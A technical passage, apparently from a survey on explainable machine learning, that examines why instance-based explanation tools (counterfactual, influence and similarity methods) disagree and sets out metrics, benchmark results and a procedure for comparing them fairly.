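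Moreira and colleagues explain their conclusion that the model has no impact by noting that a counterfactual is always faithful to the model it came from. But faithful counterfactuals should change when the model's decision boundary does, which suggests the opposite. Their other conclusion, that decision trees lead to the best counterfactuals, also seems inconsistent with the model having no impact. Mazzine and Martens had already found that a tool's performance depends on the model as well as the dataset, the measure and the query.

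The averages can also hide differences between tools. For the forest on Breast Cancer, Growing Spheres and DiCE changed almost the same number of features (7.36 and 7.40), but DiCE moved the instance more than four times as far. Which tool changes fewer features also depends on the model. Growing Spheres changes fewer for the decision tree, but DiCE changes far fewer for the neural network. Brughmans and colleagues found almost the same span for a forest and a neural network, even though about a third of one model's counterfactuals failed on the other.

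A simple model doesn't prevent disagreement either. Moreira and colleagues traced the counterfactuals for the same diabetes patient through a single, readable decision tree. Growing Spheres raised her age from 34 to 39. DiCE, which they had set not to change age or pregnancies, lowered her skin thickness from 33 to 9.9. Wachter's counterfactual was different from both. The first two differ at least partly because DiCE couldn't change age.

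### The shape of the boundary

Growing Spheres may change more features for a neural network than for a tree because their decision boundaries have different shapes. A tree's boundary consists of flat pieces, each perpendicular to one feature's axis, so the shortest way across often changes a single feature. A neural network's boundary can slope in every feature at once, so the shortest way across can change all of them.

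The shape of the decision boundary also affects how much tools disagree. In the earlier linear model, with the query at $(1,1)$ and the score $3x_1+4x_2-12$, the Euclidean tool raised $x_1$ by 0.6 and $x_2$ by 0.8, while the Manhattan tool raised only $x_2$, by 1.25. If the model is instead a tree with one split that approves everyone with $x_2$ above 2.25, both tools raise $x_2$ by 1.25 and agree.

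A deeper tree can make the tools disagree again. If reaching one approved region requires a change of 1.2 in one feature and reaching another requires changes of 0.8 in two, the first is closer by Manhattan distance (1.2 against 1.6) but the second is closer by Euclidean distance (1.13 against 1.2). Greater complexity increases disagreement here, but the tools also disagreed on the linear model, which is simple. The number of parameters or layers is therefore a poor predictor of how much counterfactual tools will disagree.

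### Evidence from feature-importance tools

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) makes the clearest claim that disagreement grows with model complexity. It compares six tools that score features, including LIME and SHAP, so its results don't apply directly to tools that return instances. On the COMPAS and German Credit datasets, the tools disagreed about a neural network at least as much as about a logistic regression. Disagreement was similar for random forests and gradient-boosted trees.

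LIME approximates a model with a simpler one. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate this way, so different tools make different mistakes. This reasoning could extend to influence functions, which approximate the loss near the trained model. It applies less well to counterfactual tools, because they can check each candidate counterfactual on the model itself.

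On COMPAS, the choice of tools affected agreement for every model tested. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the query, and consistently disagreed with gradients multiplied by the input. Those two methods differ even for a linear score, where plain gradients return each feature's weight and gradients multiplied by the input return the weight times the feature's value. Disagreement was also stronger on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has seven. Researchers who switch to a more complex model and a dataset with more features at the same time could therefore mistake the effect of the extra features for an effect of model complexity.

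### Varying complexity alone

A cleaner experiment would keep the dataset, learning algorithm and set of tools fixed, and vary only the width of a neural network or the number of leaves in a tree. Every tool would explain the same queries, limited to those on which all the models agree. The researcher would measure how much the returned instances overlap for each query, instead of comparing the tools' average scores. Schoenegger and Roth's language models varied in size, but existing models that differ in size usually differ in other ways too.

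Each model size would need several training runs with different random seeds, because a tool can return different instances for two networks of the same width. A change in width matters only if its effect is larger than this variation between seeds. A nearest-neighbour tool that uses only the raw inputs would be a useful check, since it should return the same instances for every model.

Weight decay is harder to control, because the same setting may constrain a wide network more or less than a narrow one. The researcher could run the experiment twice, once with a fixed setting and once with a setting tuned for each width, and check whether the trend appears both times.

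The experiment should also compare each tool's output with the exact answer it is meant to compute or approximate. For tree ensembles, OCEAN can find the closest counterfactual, and for small networks, retraining with fixed randomness can provide influence scores. If two tools disagree more as the model grows while both stay close to their exact answers, complexity is making the exact answers themselves diverge. If the tools also become less accurate, at least part of the growing disagreement may be estimation error.

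## What quality tests and user studies can decide

When two tools return different instances for the same query, one way to choose between them is to score both on a quality test. Researchers have built many such tests, but each suits some families of tools better than others, and a tool can rank first on one test and last on another.

### Testing influence tools by retraining

Leave-one-out correlation compares an influence tool's scores with the results of leave-one-out retraining. If $\tau_i$ is the score of training instance $z_i$, $\theta(S)$ the parameters after training on the dataset $S$, and $f$ the model's output on the query $q$, the test computes

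$$\rho\big(\{\tau_i\},\ \{f(q;\theta(S))-f(q;\theta(S\setminus z_i))\}\big)$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. The test favours influence functions, which estimate exactly this difference. In the six-point example they score 1.00, while closeness to the query scores 0.62 and the inner product scores −0.15. For neural networks a low score is harder to interpret, because the randomness of retraining can hide the effect of one instance.

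Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodeling score, which Zhu and Cangelosi later used with random halves of each dataset. For random training subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of equal size, it correlates the retrained models' outputs with the tool's summed scores:

$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau,q)=\rho\Big(\{f(q;\theta(S_j))\}_{j},\ \Big\{\sum_{z_i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j}\Big)$$

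The result is then averaged over many queries. Four subsets of the six points are enough to show how it works. The scores in the table give the effect of including a point, so removing the point has the opposite sign.

| Training subset | Actual output at the query | Sum of influence-function scores | Sum of inner products |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D, E | 0.933 | 0.060 | 2.8 |
| A, B, C | 0.600 | 0.056 | −8.4 |
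| A, B, F | 0.314 | −0.060 | 1.4 |
| D, E, F | 0.307 | −0.056 | 12.6 |

The influence function orders the top two subsets correctly but swaps the bottom two, so it scores 0.8. The inner product scores −0.4, and closeness to the query scores 0.4.

Exact leave-one-out scores also get 0.8, even though they contain no estimation error. No tool that adds up scores can put these four subsets in the right order. Ranking C, D, E above A, B, C requires D and E to have a higher total than A and B, but ranking A, B, F above D, E, F requires D and E to have a lower total. The effect of a point depends on which other points are present, which a fixed score can't represent.

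*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) shows that interactions between training examples matter in language models too. If a question needs three facts from three documents, each document helps only alongside the other two. When the paper predicted the results of fine-tuning on different sets of factual associations, a model with fixed contributions explained 58% of the variance on unseen subsets, while one that allowed interactions explained 67%.

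The linear datamodeling score also predictably favors datamodels, an earlier method. This method trains models on many random subsets of the data and fits the scores that best predict their outputs, so datamodels are fitted to almost the same quantity that the test measures. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and treat datamodels as an "oracle". Their own tool, TRAK, matched datamodels on an image task and a language task with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. Influence functions and similarity tools did much worse. That is a good reason not to use similarity to predict the results of retraining, but a user who wants to see a comparable case doesn't need such a prediction.

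A third test, brittleness, removes the instances that the tool ranks as most supportive and retrains the model. If $T_k$ is the set of the top $k$ instances and $h_S$ is the classifier trained on $S$, the result for one query is

$$k^*(q)=\min\{k:\ h_{S\setminus T_k}(q)\neq h_S(q)\}$$

A lower number is better because it means the tool has found a smaller set on which the prediction depends. With the least-squares model, no removal can change the class of the query at 1.4, so the test can't distinguish between the tools. With the threshold model and a query at 0.3, removing D is enough to change the class. A nearest-neighbour tool and an influence tool that measures distance from the threshold both rank D first, so each gets 1. A tool that ranks the positive points by how typical they are removes E before D, so it gets 2.

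The brittleness test therefore favours any tool whose top instances support the current prediction, whatever the reason. Yadav and Chaudhuri's removal experiment on CIFAR-10 was a version of this test with $k$ fixed in advance, and nearest neighbours did about as well as influence functions. A tool that ranks by absolute influence is at a disadvantage because it uses some of its removals on harmful instances such as F.

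### How settings change a tool's score

A poor score may reflect a tool's settings more than its algorithm. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the settings of influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and a related tool, LoGra. They used a small network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and computed the linear datamodeling score from 50 retrained models in each case.

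For one version of influence functions, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the score. A difference of that size could easily reverse the ranking of two tools in a benchmark. The best settings also varied between models. Computing scores from the checkpoint after five epochs worked best on MNIST but poorly on CIFAR.

Settings can also interact. TRAK compresses gradients by projecting them onto fewer dimensions, and Park and colleagues found that keeping more dimensions sometimes lowered its score. Wang and colleagues traced this to damping that was too weak, and found that more dimensions gave better results once the damping was tuned.

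Benchmarks mostly copy the settings from the papers that introduced each tool, according to Wang and colleagues, so they partly measure how well those settings suit the new data. Tuning every tool would be fairer, but scoring each candidate setting requires retraining dozens or hundreds of models. Wang and colleagues offer a way to choose the damping without retraining. Their method is designed for the linear datamodeling score, so someone using the tool for another purpose may want a different value.

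### DATE-LM and other task-based tests

Task-based tests check whether a tool's ranking is useful for a job. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for language models built around three such tests. In data selection, a model is trained on the instances a tool ranks highest and then evaluated on standard tests. In toxicity filtering, the tool has to find fewer than 100 unsafe records among 10,000 harmless conversations. In factual attribution, it has to find the training records that support a statement.

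The table gives results for Llama models with eight billion parameters. The filtering columns show the area under the precision–recall curve. The factual column shows recall at 50, which is the share of supporting records that appear in a tool's top 50. LESS is a gradient tool that adjusts for the Adam optimiser and normalises its vectors.

| Tool | Filtering | Filtering with look-alikes | Factual attribution | Accuracy on MMLU after data selection |
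|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 | 61.2% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 | 58.4% |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 | 60.0% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 | 0.226 | – |
| BM25 (word overlap) | – | – | 0.313 | 59.5% |
| Random selection | – | – | – | 60.2% |

Feature similarity was almost perfect at filtering unsafe records until Jiao and colleagues added safe records that resemble them, such as a toxic request followed by a refusal. Its score then fell from 0.989 to 0.585, while the score of Wildguard, a classifier trained to detect unsafe text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. Without these added records, a tool could succeed by recognising the subject or style of a conversation, regardless of what the model learned from it.

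The factual test had a similar problem in earlier benchmarks, where BM25 often did best because the supporting records shared many words with the query. Jiao and colleagues removed this advantage by changing names in the records, such as Microsoft to Google, so that a tool had to trace a false fact to its source. Their figures only partly support their conclusion that attribution tools then consistently outperformed simple similarity. For the eight-billion-parameter model, feature similarity did as well as gradient cosine and much better than LESS and the gradient dot product.

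The tools differed least on data selection. Three random selections gave accuracies between 59.4% and 60.9% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, so the results for LESS and BM25 are indistinguishable from those of random selection. A weighted form of feature similarity did best, at 62.4%. When Jiao and colleagues selected data for pretraining instead, every method beat random selection, but by less than one percentage point at the later of two training stages.

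No tool performed best on every task. Success at a task doesn't prove that a tool measured influence, so Jiao and colleagues also retrained some models. Removing the 30 records that LESS ranked as most unsafe made the model safer, which is better evidence than task success that those records had affected the model's behaviour.

Researchers can also test a tool by planting the cause of a prediction. In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) add a fixed visual mark to some training images of one class, so that the model may learn to associate the mark with the class. They then add the mark to test images from other classes and keep those that the model now assigns to the marked class. The tool passes if the training image it ranks highest carries the mark. Few training images are marked, so a random choice would pass only 3% of the time. A visual similarity tool might still pass by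 matching the mark itself.

### Testing similarity tools

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, designed tests for tools that justify a prediction with a similar training instance. In the identical-class test, a tool passes on a query if its top instance $\bar z$ has the label that the model predicted:

$$\bar z=\underset{z\in S}{\arg\max}\ R(q,z),\qquad \bar y=\hat y$$

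Here $R$ is the tool's relevance score, $\bar y$ the label of $\bar z$, and $\hat y$ the prediction. The explanation "This is a cat because a similar image was a dog" would make little sense to a user.

The identical-subclass test is stricter. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two new ones, trained a model to tell them apart, and checked whether the top instance came from the same original class as the query. If cats and frogs are both in class A, a tool explaining a prediction for a cat should return a cat. They also borrowed a randomisation test, which compares the tool's ranking for the trained model with its ranking for an untrained one. If the two rankings are highly correlated, the tool's ranking depends little on what the model has learned.

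They applied these tests to 14 relevance scores on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, with 500 queries and ten repeats for each test. The table gives average pass rates for seven of the scores.

| Relevance score | Identical class | Identical subclass | Randomisation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 99.6% | 75.3% | Passed |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | 88.8% | 63.6% | Passed |
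| Cosine, all hidden layers | 87.1% | 73.8% | Failed |
| Relative influence | 77.9% | 65.9% | Passed |
| Gradient dot product | 70.1% | 40.3% | Passed |
| Distance between raw inputs | 61.5% | 64.4% | Failed |
| Influence function | 37.2% | 30.9% | Passed |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine, but its success on the class test follows partly from its formula, because the factor that compares the model's errors on the two instances can't be negative when their labels match. That factor alone did no better than chance on the subclass test, so gradient cosine's success there must come from the rest of the gradient.

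The tests are meant as minimal requirements, and passing them isn't sufficient. A tool that picked any random training instance with the predicted label would score 100% on the class test while explaining almost nothing. That tool would fail the subclass test, but one that used a separate image encoder and ignored the model would pass. Even raw-input distance, which also ignores the model, did slightly better on the subclass test than the cosine of the last hidden layer. Tools that ignore the model fail the randomisation test, but passing it shows only that a ranking changes with the model, not that it changes for the right reasons.

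Hanawa and colleagues make clear that the tests are necessary only for similarity tools. A native counterfactual has to come from a class the model did not predict, so a perfect counterfactual tool would score close to zero on the class test. An influence tool may also be right to return an instance from another class, if that instance shaped the prediction.

A test in *AIDE* reverses the order of two tools for this reason. The test uses a collection of text messages labelled as spam or not, with rules planted in it. One rule is that French messages are usually spam, planted by adding 110 French messages, 88 labelled as spam and 22 as not spam. When a tool explains why the model marked a French message as spam, its supporting instances should include the French spam, and its opposing instances should include the French messages labelled as not spam.

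AIDE itself got 99% of the supporting instances and 90% of the opposing ones right, compared with 93% and 91% for influence functions, 59% and 25% for relative influence, and 22% and 30% for TracIn. Relative influence had done far better on both of Hanawa and colleagues' tests, but it plays down instances with a high loss, and those are the correct answers here.

### Scoring counterfactual tools

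Four properties dominate the evaluation of counterfactuals: validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021), in *CARLA*, a library for benchmarking these tools, define proximity ($c_1$) and sparsity ($c_0$) for a counterfactual $x'$ with $d$ features as

$$c_1=\frac1d\lVert x'-q\rVert_1\qquad\qquad c_0=\frac1d\lVert x'-q\rVert_0$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute changes and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the features that changed. Plausibility has no agreed formula. CARLA uses the share of a counterfactual's $k$ nearest data points that the model puts in the same class as the counterfactual:

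$$\mathrm{yNN}=1-\frac1k\sum_{x_j\in k\mathrm{NN}(x')}|h(x')-h(x_j)|$$

with the two classes coded as 0 and 1, and then averages over all counterfactuals.

In the six-point example, the generated counterfactual at −0.01 is 1.41 from the query. Its two nearest points are C and D, so its yNN with $k=2$ is 0.5. The native counterfactual, C, is 2.4 from the query, but its two nearest points are C itself and B, so its yNN is 1. The generated counterfactual therefore scores better on proximity, and the native one on plausibility.

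CARLA compared 11 tools and found no overall winner. These are some of its results for a neural network on the Adult dataset. A change is redundant if undoing it alone would not lose the new prediction.

| Tool | Success rate | Redundant changes | yNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LIME, linear approximation | 28% | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| DiCE, gradient search | 100% | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Growing Spheres, random search | 100% | 3.77 | 0.30 |
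| Wachter, gradient search | 50% | 4.45 | 0.23 |
| FACE-KNN, real instances | 100% | 5.11 | 0.60 |
| CLUE, generative model | 100% | 8.05 | 0.82 |

AR-LIME made no redundant changes but failed on 72% of queries, so someone comparing tools only on redundancy would choose one that usually fails. CLUE had the best plausibility here, but its yNN dropped to 0.33 with a logistic regression model.

The yNN measure also depends on how common each class is. On a credit dataset in which 93% of people are in the favourable class, tools that use generative models or real instances scored between 0.98 and 1.00. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a data point picked at random would match the favourable class about 93% of the time, assuming the model's predictions roughly follow the labels.

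### Target classes and plausibility measures

With more than two classes, the result also depends on the counterfactual's target class. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) ran five tools on nine image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tried to turn each of 100 images into every other class. The table gives their MNIST results, averaged over classifiers.

| Tool | Reached the target, all targets | Reached at least one target | Euclidean distance | IM1 (lower is better) | Similarity to target class | Moran's I |
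|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 69% | 99% | 15.7 | 3.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Min-Edit | 62% | 98% | 15.8 | 3.46 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| PIECE | 27% | 79% | 15.5 | 3.03 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Alibi-CF | 61% | 77% | 5.4 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Alibi-Proto-CF | 67% | 100% | 23.7 | 1.08 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

PIECE looks slightly better than Alibi-CF if reaching any one class is enough, but it succeeds less than half as often when it has to reach all of them. Its success rate also varied greatly by target. It turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%, so a benchmark that picked one target per image could make the same tool look good or bad. Some of these failures were timeouts, and a longer time limit would have raised the rates.

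The last three columns all measure plausibility, in different ways. IM1 uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, trained on one class each. It divides the reconstruction error of the target class's autoencoder by that of the original class's, so a low value means the image looks more like the target. The similarity column compares the counterfactual with real images of the target class. Moran's I, which Kareem and colleagues adapted from geography, measures whether neighbouring pixels have similar values. For $n$ pixels with values $x_i$ and mean $\bar x$, it is

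$$I=\frac{n}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 for adjacent pixels and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of these weights. A checkerboard pattern, which no handwritten digit contains, lowers the score. A smooth blur would score highly, however, so Moran's I can rule out some bad images but can't identify good ones.

The plausibility measures hardly agree with each other. Across 22,877 MNIST counterfactuals, IM1 and similarity to the target class had a correlation of 0.014. Perfect agreement would be −1, because a lower IM1 is better. Moran's I and similarity had a correlation of 0.262 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10. Two papers that test the same tools on the same images may therefore reach different conclusions if they report different plausibility measures.

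### Tools tend to win on what they optimise

Alibi-Proto-CF has by far the best IM1 on MNIST but the worst distance, similarity and Moran's I in the table. Its developers also invented IM1, and its objective includes a penalty based on an autoencoder's reconstruction error, so its IM1 score is partly a check that the search did what they intended. They also invented a companion measure, IM2, on which the tool did worst, so designing both the tool and the test doesn't guarantee a good score.

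The same pattern appears in the other families. Datamodels do well on the linear datamodeling score, and gradient cosine does well on the identical-class test. In CARLA, CEM made the smallest total change, and its objective directly penalises that total. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, papers that introduce counterfactual tools generally show an improvement on selected measures, which the tools are often designed to satisfy.

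It is fair for a tool to optimise a quantity that users care about. For example, an applicant who wants the smallest possible change should prefer the tool that minimises change. But scoring best on that quantity doesn't show that the tool is better in general, and it reveals little about a tool designed for a different goal.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods* recommends running several tools and choosing among their counterfactuals with an ideal-point method, introduced in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*. The method discards every candidate that is worse than another on one criterion and no better on the rest. It then combines the best value found for each criterion into an ideal point and picks the remaining candidate closest to it.

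Suppose four valid counterfactuals for the rejected loan applicant have these distances and numbers of changed features.

| Candidate | Distance | Features changed | Gap to ideal, rescaled | Gap to ideal, original units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 4 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Q | 1.20 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| R | 1.05 | 2 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| S | 1.30 | 2 | Discarded | Discarded |

S drops out because Q is closer and changes fewer features. The ideal has a distance of 1.00 and one changed feature. Q is closest to the ideal in the original units, but R is closest if each criterion is rescaled so that the remaining candidates range from 0 to 1.

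The method spares users from stating how much each criterion matters to them. But the choice of scale has the same effect as a set of weights, so whoever chooses the scale is still making that decision. The method also works only for candidates that share the same criteria. Users can apply it to two counterfactuals, but not to a counterfactual and an influential training record, because the two can't sensibly be compared on distance or number of changed features.

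### Studies with people

If explanations are for people, their effect on people could provide a common measure, but the evidence so far is thin. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods*, one survey of 381 papers on explainable AI found that only 5% explicitly focused on evaluating explanations in depth. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes the results of earlier studies as mixed across many domains.

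*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) compared two kinds of example with 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. Normative examples showed other people's drawings of the object the user was asked to draw, much as a prototype tool would. Comparative examples showed similar-looking drawings of other objects, which are closer to native counterfactuals.

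When the network failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and rated its ability more highly. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinions, possibly because they exposed the network's limitations. These results do not show that normative examples are better explanations. The network had just failed, so an explanation that made people think less of it may have been more informative. People can also feel that they understand a system without being able to predict what it will do.

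The user study of *AIDE* was much smaller, with 33 unpaid volunteers ranging from master's students to professors. They rated explanations of a correct, a wrong and an ambiguous image classification on a five-point scale. Each explanation showed training images in two or four groups. According to the published counts, 31 of the 33 volunteers agreed that the explanation helped them understand the correct prediction, 26 agreed for the wrong one and 24 for the ambiguous one. All 33 found the contrast between groups of images useful.

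These figures are high, but there is nothing to compare them with. The researchers left out other tools because they worried that volunteers would guess which one was theirs and favour it. They could have avoided this by showing each volunteer only one tool without saying who made it. The study also asked only for opinions, so it can't show whether the volunteers understood the model correctly. It used only one example of each type of prediction.

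*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods* reports a survey of 148 people that directly compared three tools for explaining image classifications. All three highlight parts of the picture. ProtoPNet compares the highlighted parts with learned prototypes, ACE looks for visual concepts, and RISE hides random parts of the image to find which parts matter. Respondents saw up to six unlabelled explanations for each animal photograph and picked up to two favourites. ProtoPNet scored highest with 1,045 points, followed by ACE with 763 and RISE with 643.

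But the winner depended on the animal. ProtoPNet was strongest for the zebra, panda and tiger, while ACE won for the bison and nearly tied for the elephant. People who had used explanation tools before preferred ProtoPNet, and those who hadn't preferred ACE. Respondents' choices also correlated with the features they already expected to matter, such as a tiger's stripes or an elephant's trunk. They may therefore have preferred explanations that matched their own reasoning, whether or not those explanations reflected how the network worked.

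Presentation can affect the results too. In a pilot for the same survey, the different graphical styles of the three tools confused people, so the researcher redrew all the explanations in one style. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, studied presentation on its own. They kept the training instances, classifier and recommendation the same, but arranged the instances as a grid, a tree or a graph and drew each one as an image or a chart of its features. The choice between image and chart strongly affected trust, and the layout had a moderate effect. If one tool displays its instances as photographs and another as a table of numbers, differences in a study's results may come from the display rather than the instances.

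### Can a shared task rank tools from different families?

Researchers can compare tools that answer different questions by giving people a shared task and scoring what they do, rather than scoring the instances themselves. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) did this with 286 participants, each of whom saw only one kind of explanation, such as counterfactuals or similar past cases. The outcomes included performance, efficiency, trust and compliance, and the researchers highlight the benefits of counterfactuals. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance* gave people either examples or feature scores for two prediction tasks, and found that people made better decisions with the examples.

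A user study can validly rank tools for the task it uses, but the task largely determines which tool wins. If participants have to say which change would get a loan approved, a counterfactual tool practically supplies the answer. Finding mislabelled training records favours an influence tool, and judging whether an applicant resembles past customers favours a nearest-neighbour tool. Three well-designed studies, one for each task, would therefore produce three different winners.

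When a study asks people to predict the model's decision on new applicants, the choice of applicants can favor one family of explanations, even though none of the families answers that question directly. People who have seen counterfactuals should do well on applicants close to the decision boundary, because a counterfactual shows where part of the boundary is. If the applicants are typical members of each class, prototypes should be enough.

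The outcome a study measures matters as much as the task it sets. An explanation can increase compliance by persuading people to accept the model's advice, even when the advice is wrong. A study of whether a tool helps people rely on a model appropriately has to include some wrong predictions and count how often people reject them. The most trusted tool could have the lowest count.

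## A procedure for comparing tools fairly

No single comparison can rank every tool, because different tasks favour different families. In *Explanation-by-Example Based on Item Response Theory*, Cardoso, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) doubted that even a narrower comparison could be objective. They expected the results of instance-based tools to vary with each tool's base algorithm and with the model's complexity. This is a serious obstacle for a researcher who only runs the tools and counts matches, but a much smaller one for a researcher who controls the other causes of disagreement.

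### Choosing one question

The first step is to write down the question before running any tool, in enough detail that two perfect tools would have to give the same answer or equally good ones. For influence tools, this means giving the full specification. For counterfactual tools, it means stating the distance measure, the features that may change, and what the explanation guarantees.

It is easy to overlook what an explanation guarantees. If a bank tells an applicant that an income of $35,000 would have got her the loan, this could hold only for her, with everything else about her unchanged, or for anyone with that income. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* proves that no tool can give the second, stronger guarantee, mention only values that the applicant doesn't already have, and still answer every query. Two tools that give up different properties will disagree even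 if both work perfectly.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, show how comparing tools can mislead when the question being tested is unstated. They tested six tools designed to return counterfactuals that still work after a bank updates its model. Earlier papers had tested each tool against updates their authors chose, so the published scores measured different things. On a breast cancer dataset, 94% of the counterfactuals from one tool, APΔS, still worked after small random changes to the model's parameters, but only 11% still worked after the model was retrained from a new random start.

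The researcher then groups the tools by the question each one answers and ranks them for quality only within a group. Measuring overlap between tools in different groups is still useful for describing how much their answers differ, but it doesn't show that either tool is wrong.

### Fixing everything except the tools

All tools in a group should explain the same trained model on the same queries, with the same data split, preprocessing and distance. Furman and colleagues point out that rankings of counterfactual tools are unstable partly because these choices differ between papers. A tool may then look better only because its model was easier to explain.

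Even the scaling of features can decide which counterfactual is closest. Suppose one candidate raises an applicant's income by $10,000 and another shortens the loan by 12 months. In the bank's data, incomes span $500,000 because of one very rich applicant, and loan lengths span 60 months. If the researcher divides each change by the feature's range, the income change is closer, at 0.02 against 0.20. If the researcher instead divides by the median absolute deviation, say $5,000 for income and 8 months for loan length, the loan change is closer, at 1.5 against 2.0.

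Each tool should also get the same amount of tuning, on data that the final test doesn't use. This is hard to do perfectly. Kostrzewa and Zięba used separate models for tuning and testing, but they tried six settings for Wachter and colleagues' search method and only one for RBR, another tool. RBR might have done better if they had tried more settings.

Tools need a common limit on computing time because their speeds differ greatly. In Furman and colleagues' benchmark, average times ranged from under one second to over 470 seconds. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* recommends setting limits in model evaluations or iterations, since a faster computer can do more searching in the same time. But an evaluation and a gradient step take different amounts of computation, so it helps to report time as well, and to repeat the comparison with a higher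 limit to see whether the tools' ranking changes.

### Counting failures

A tool can fail by returning nothing or by returning an instance that doesn't answer the question. Kostrzewa and Zięba multiply three rates: the share of queries for which a tool returns a candidate, the share of candidates that are valid for the original model, and the share of valid candidates that survive a model update.

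On a wine-quality dataset, a simple nearest-neighbour tool gave a lasting counterfactual for 82.0% of queries, compared with 67.8% for ROAR-LIME. ROAR-LIME returned a candidate for every query, but only 72.8% of its candidates were valid. Counting only valid candidates reverses the ranking, because 93.1% of ROAR-LIME's survived, compared with 82.0% of the nearest-neighbour tool's.

The queries that both tools answer may be the easy ones, so anyone reporting agreement should also state how many queries were excluded and whether those had anything in common, such as being far from the decision boundary.

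### Repeating over seeds

From a single run, a researcher can't tell whether a difference between tools is real or due to chance. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) notes that retraining on identical data generally produces a different model, so it treats the result of training as a distribution. Some counterfactual tools also use randomness in their search. The researcher should therefore repeat the comparison with several seeds for the model and several for the tool, and measure how consistent each tool's explanations are across them.

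Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, did this for three influence tools and a similarity tool. Their model learned to classify tabular data from 5,000 small artificial datasets, each counted as one training instance. Each tool's rankings from repeated runs had an average correlation with one another of 0.70 to 0.85. A correlation of 0.75 between two different tools would therefore be about as high as anyone could expect here.

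Rankings of whole groups of instances, such as all those with missing values, were slightly more stable, at 0.72 to 0.91. One likely reason is that similar instances can replace each other, so one run relies on one of them and the next run on another. If a dataset contains many near-copies, the researcher should measure agreement on groups as well as on single instances.

The comparison also depends on how stability is measured. *f-INE* (2025) divides the standard deviation of an instance's score over three seeds by the absolute value of its mean. Averaged over a full dataset, this ratio was 64% lower for the paper's own tool than for LESS. However, the ratio becomes huge when an instance's mean score is near zero, so a few unimportant instances can dominate the average. The overlap between top-ten lists doesn't have this problem.

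### Comparing outputs of different form

Native and generated counterfactuals almost never match exactly, so one option is to compare which features of the query each one changes, in which direction and by how much. Another is to replace the generated instance with the nearest native one, provided that the model puts the native one in the target class.

The six-point example shows why that condition is necessary. With an intercept in the model, the boundary is at 0.5 and the generated counterfactual is just below it. The nearest training point is D, at 1, but D is on the same side of the boundary as the query. The nearest point on the other side is C, which is also what the native tool returns.

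A researcher can compare one instance with a ranking by looking up the instance's position in it. If an influence tool ranks a native counterfactual 12th out of 1,000, a randomly chosen instance would do at least as well 1.2% of the time. In the six-point example, C ties for fourth place by absolute influence, so its average rank is 4.5, slightly worse than the 3.5 expected by chance.

Sets of unequal size need a baseline that takes their sizes into account. Two random sets of $a$ and $b$ instances from a dataset of $n$ share on average

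$$\frac{ab}{n}$$

instances. Five prototypes and the top 50 of 1,000 influential instances would share 0.25 by chance. If they share four, the overlap is 80% of the smaller set but only 8% of the larger one, so a report should give both figures. The researcher could also cut the ranking to five, which makes the sizes equal but ignores the rest of the list.

### An illustrative case: reading an overlap of three

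In a hypothetical example, two influence tools each return a top-ten list from 1,000 training instances, and the lists share three instances on average. Two random lists would share an average of $10\times10/1000=0.1$ instances, and would share three or more only about once in 12,000 tries, so the tools' lists clearly overlap more than chance would explain.

Whether three shared instances out of ten is low depends on how stable each tool is. If only six of the first tool's ten instances stay the same when the researcher changes the seed, ten was never a realistic target for agreement between the two tools.

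Let $p_i$ be the share of runs in which the first tool's list includes instance $i$, and $q_i$ the same for the second tool. If all runs use independent seeds, the first tool's average overlap with itself is $\sum p_i^2$, the second's is $\sum q_i^2$, and the overlap between the tools is $\sum p_iq_i$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives an upper limit:

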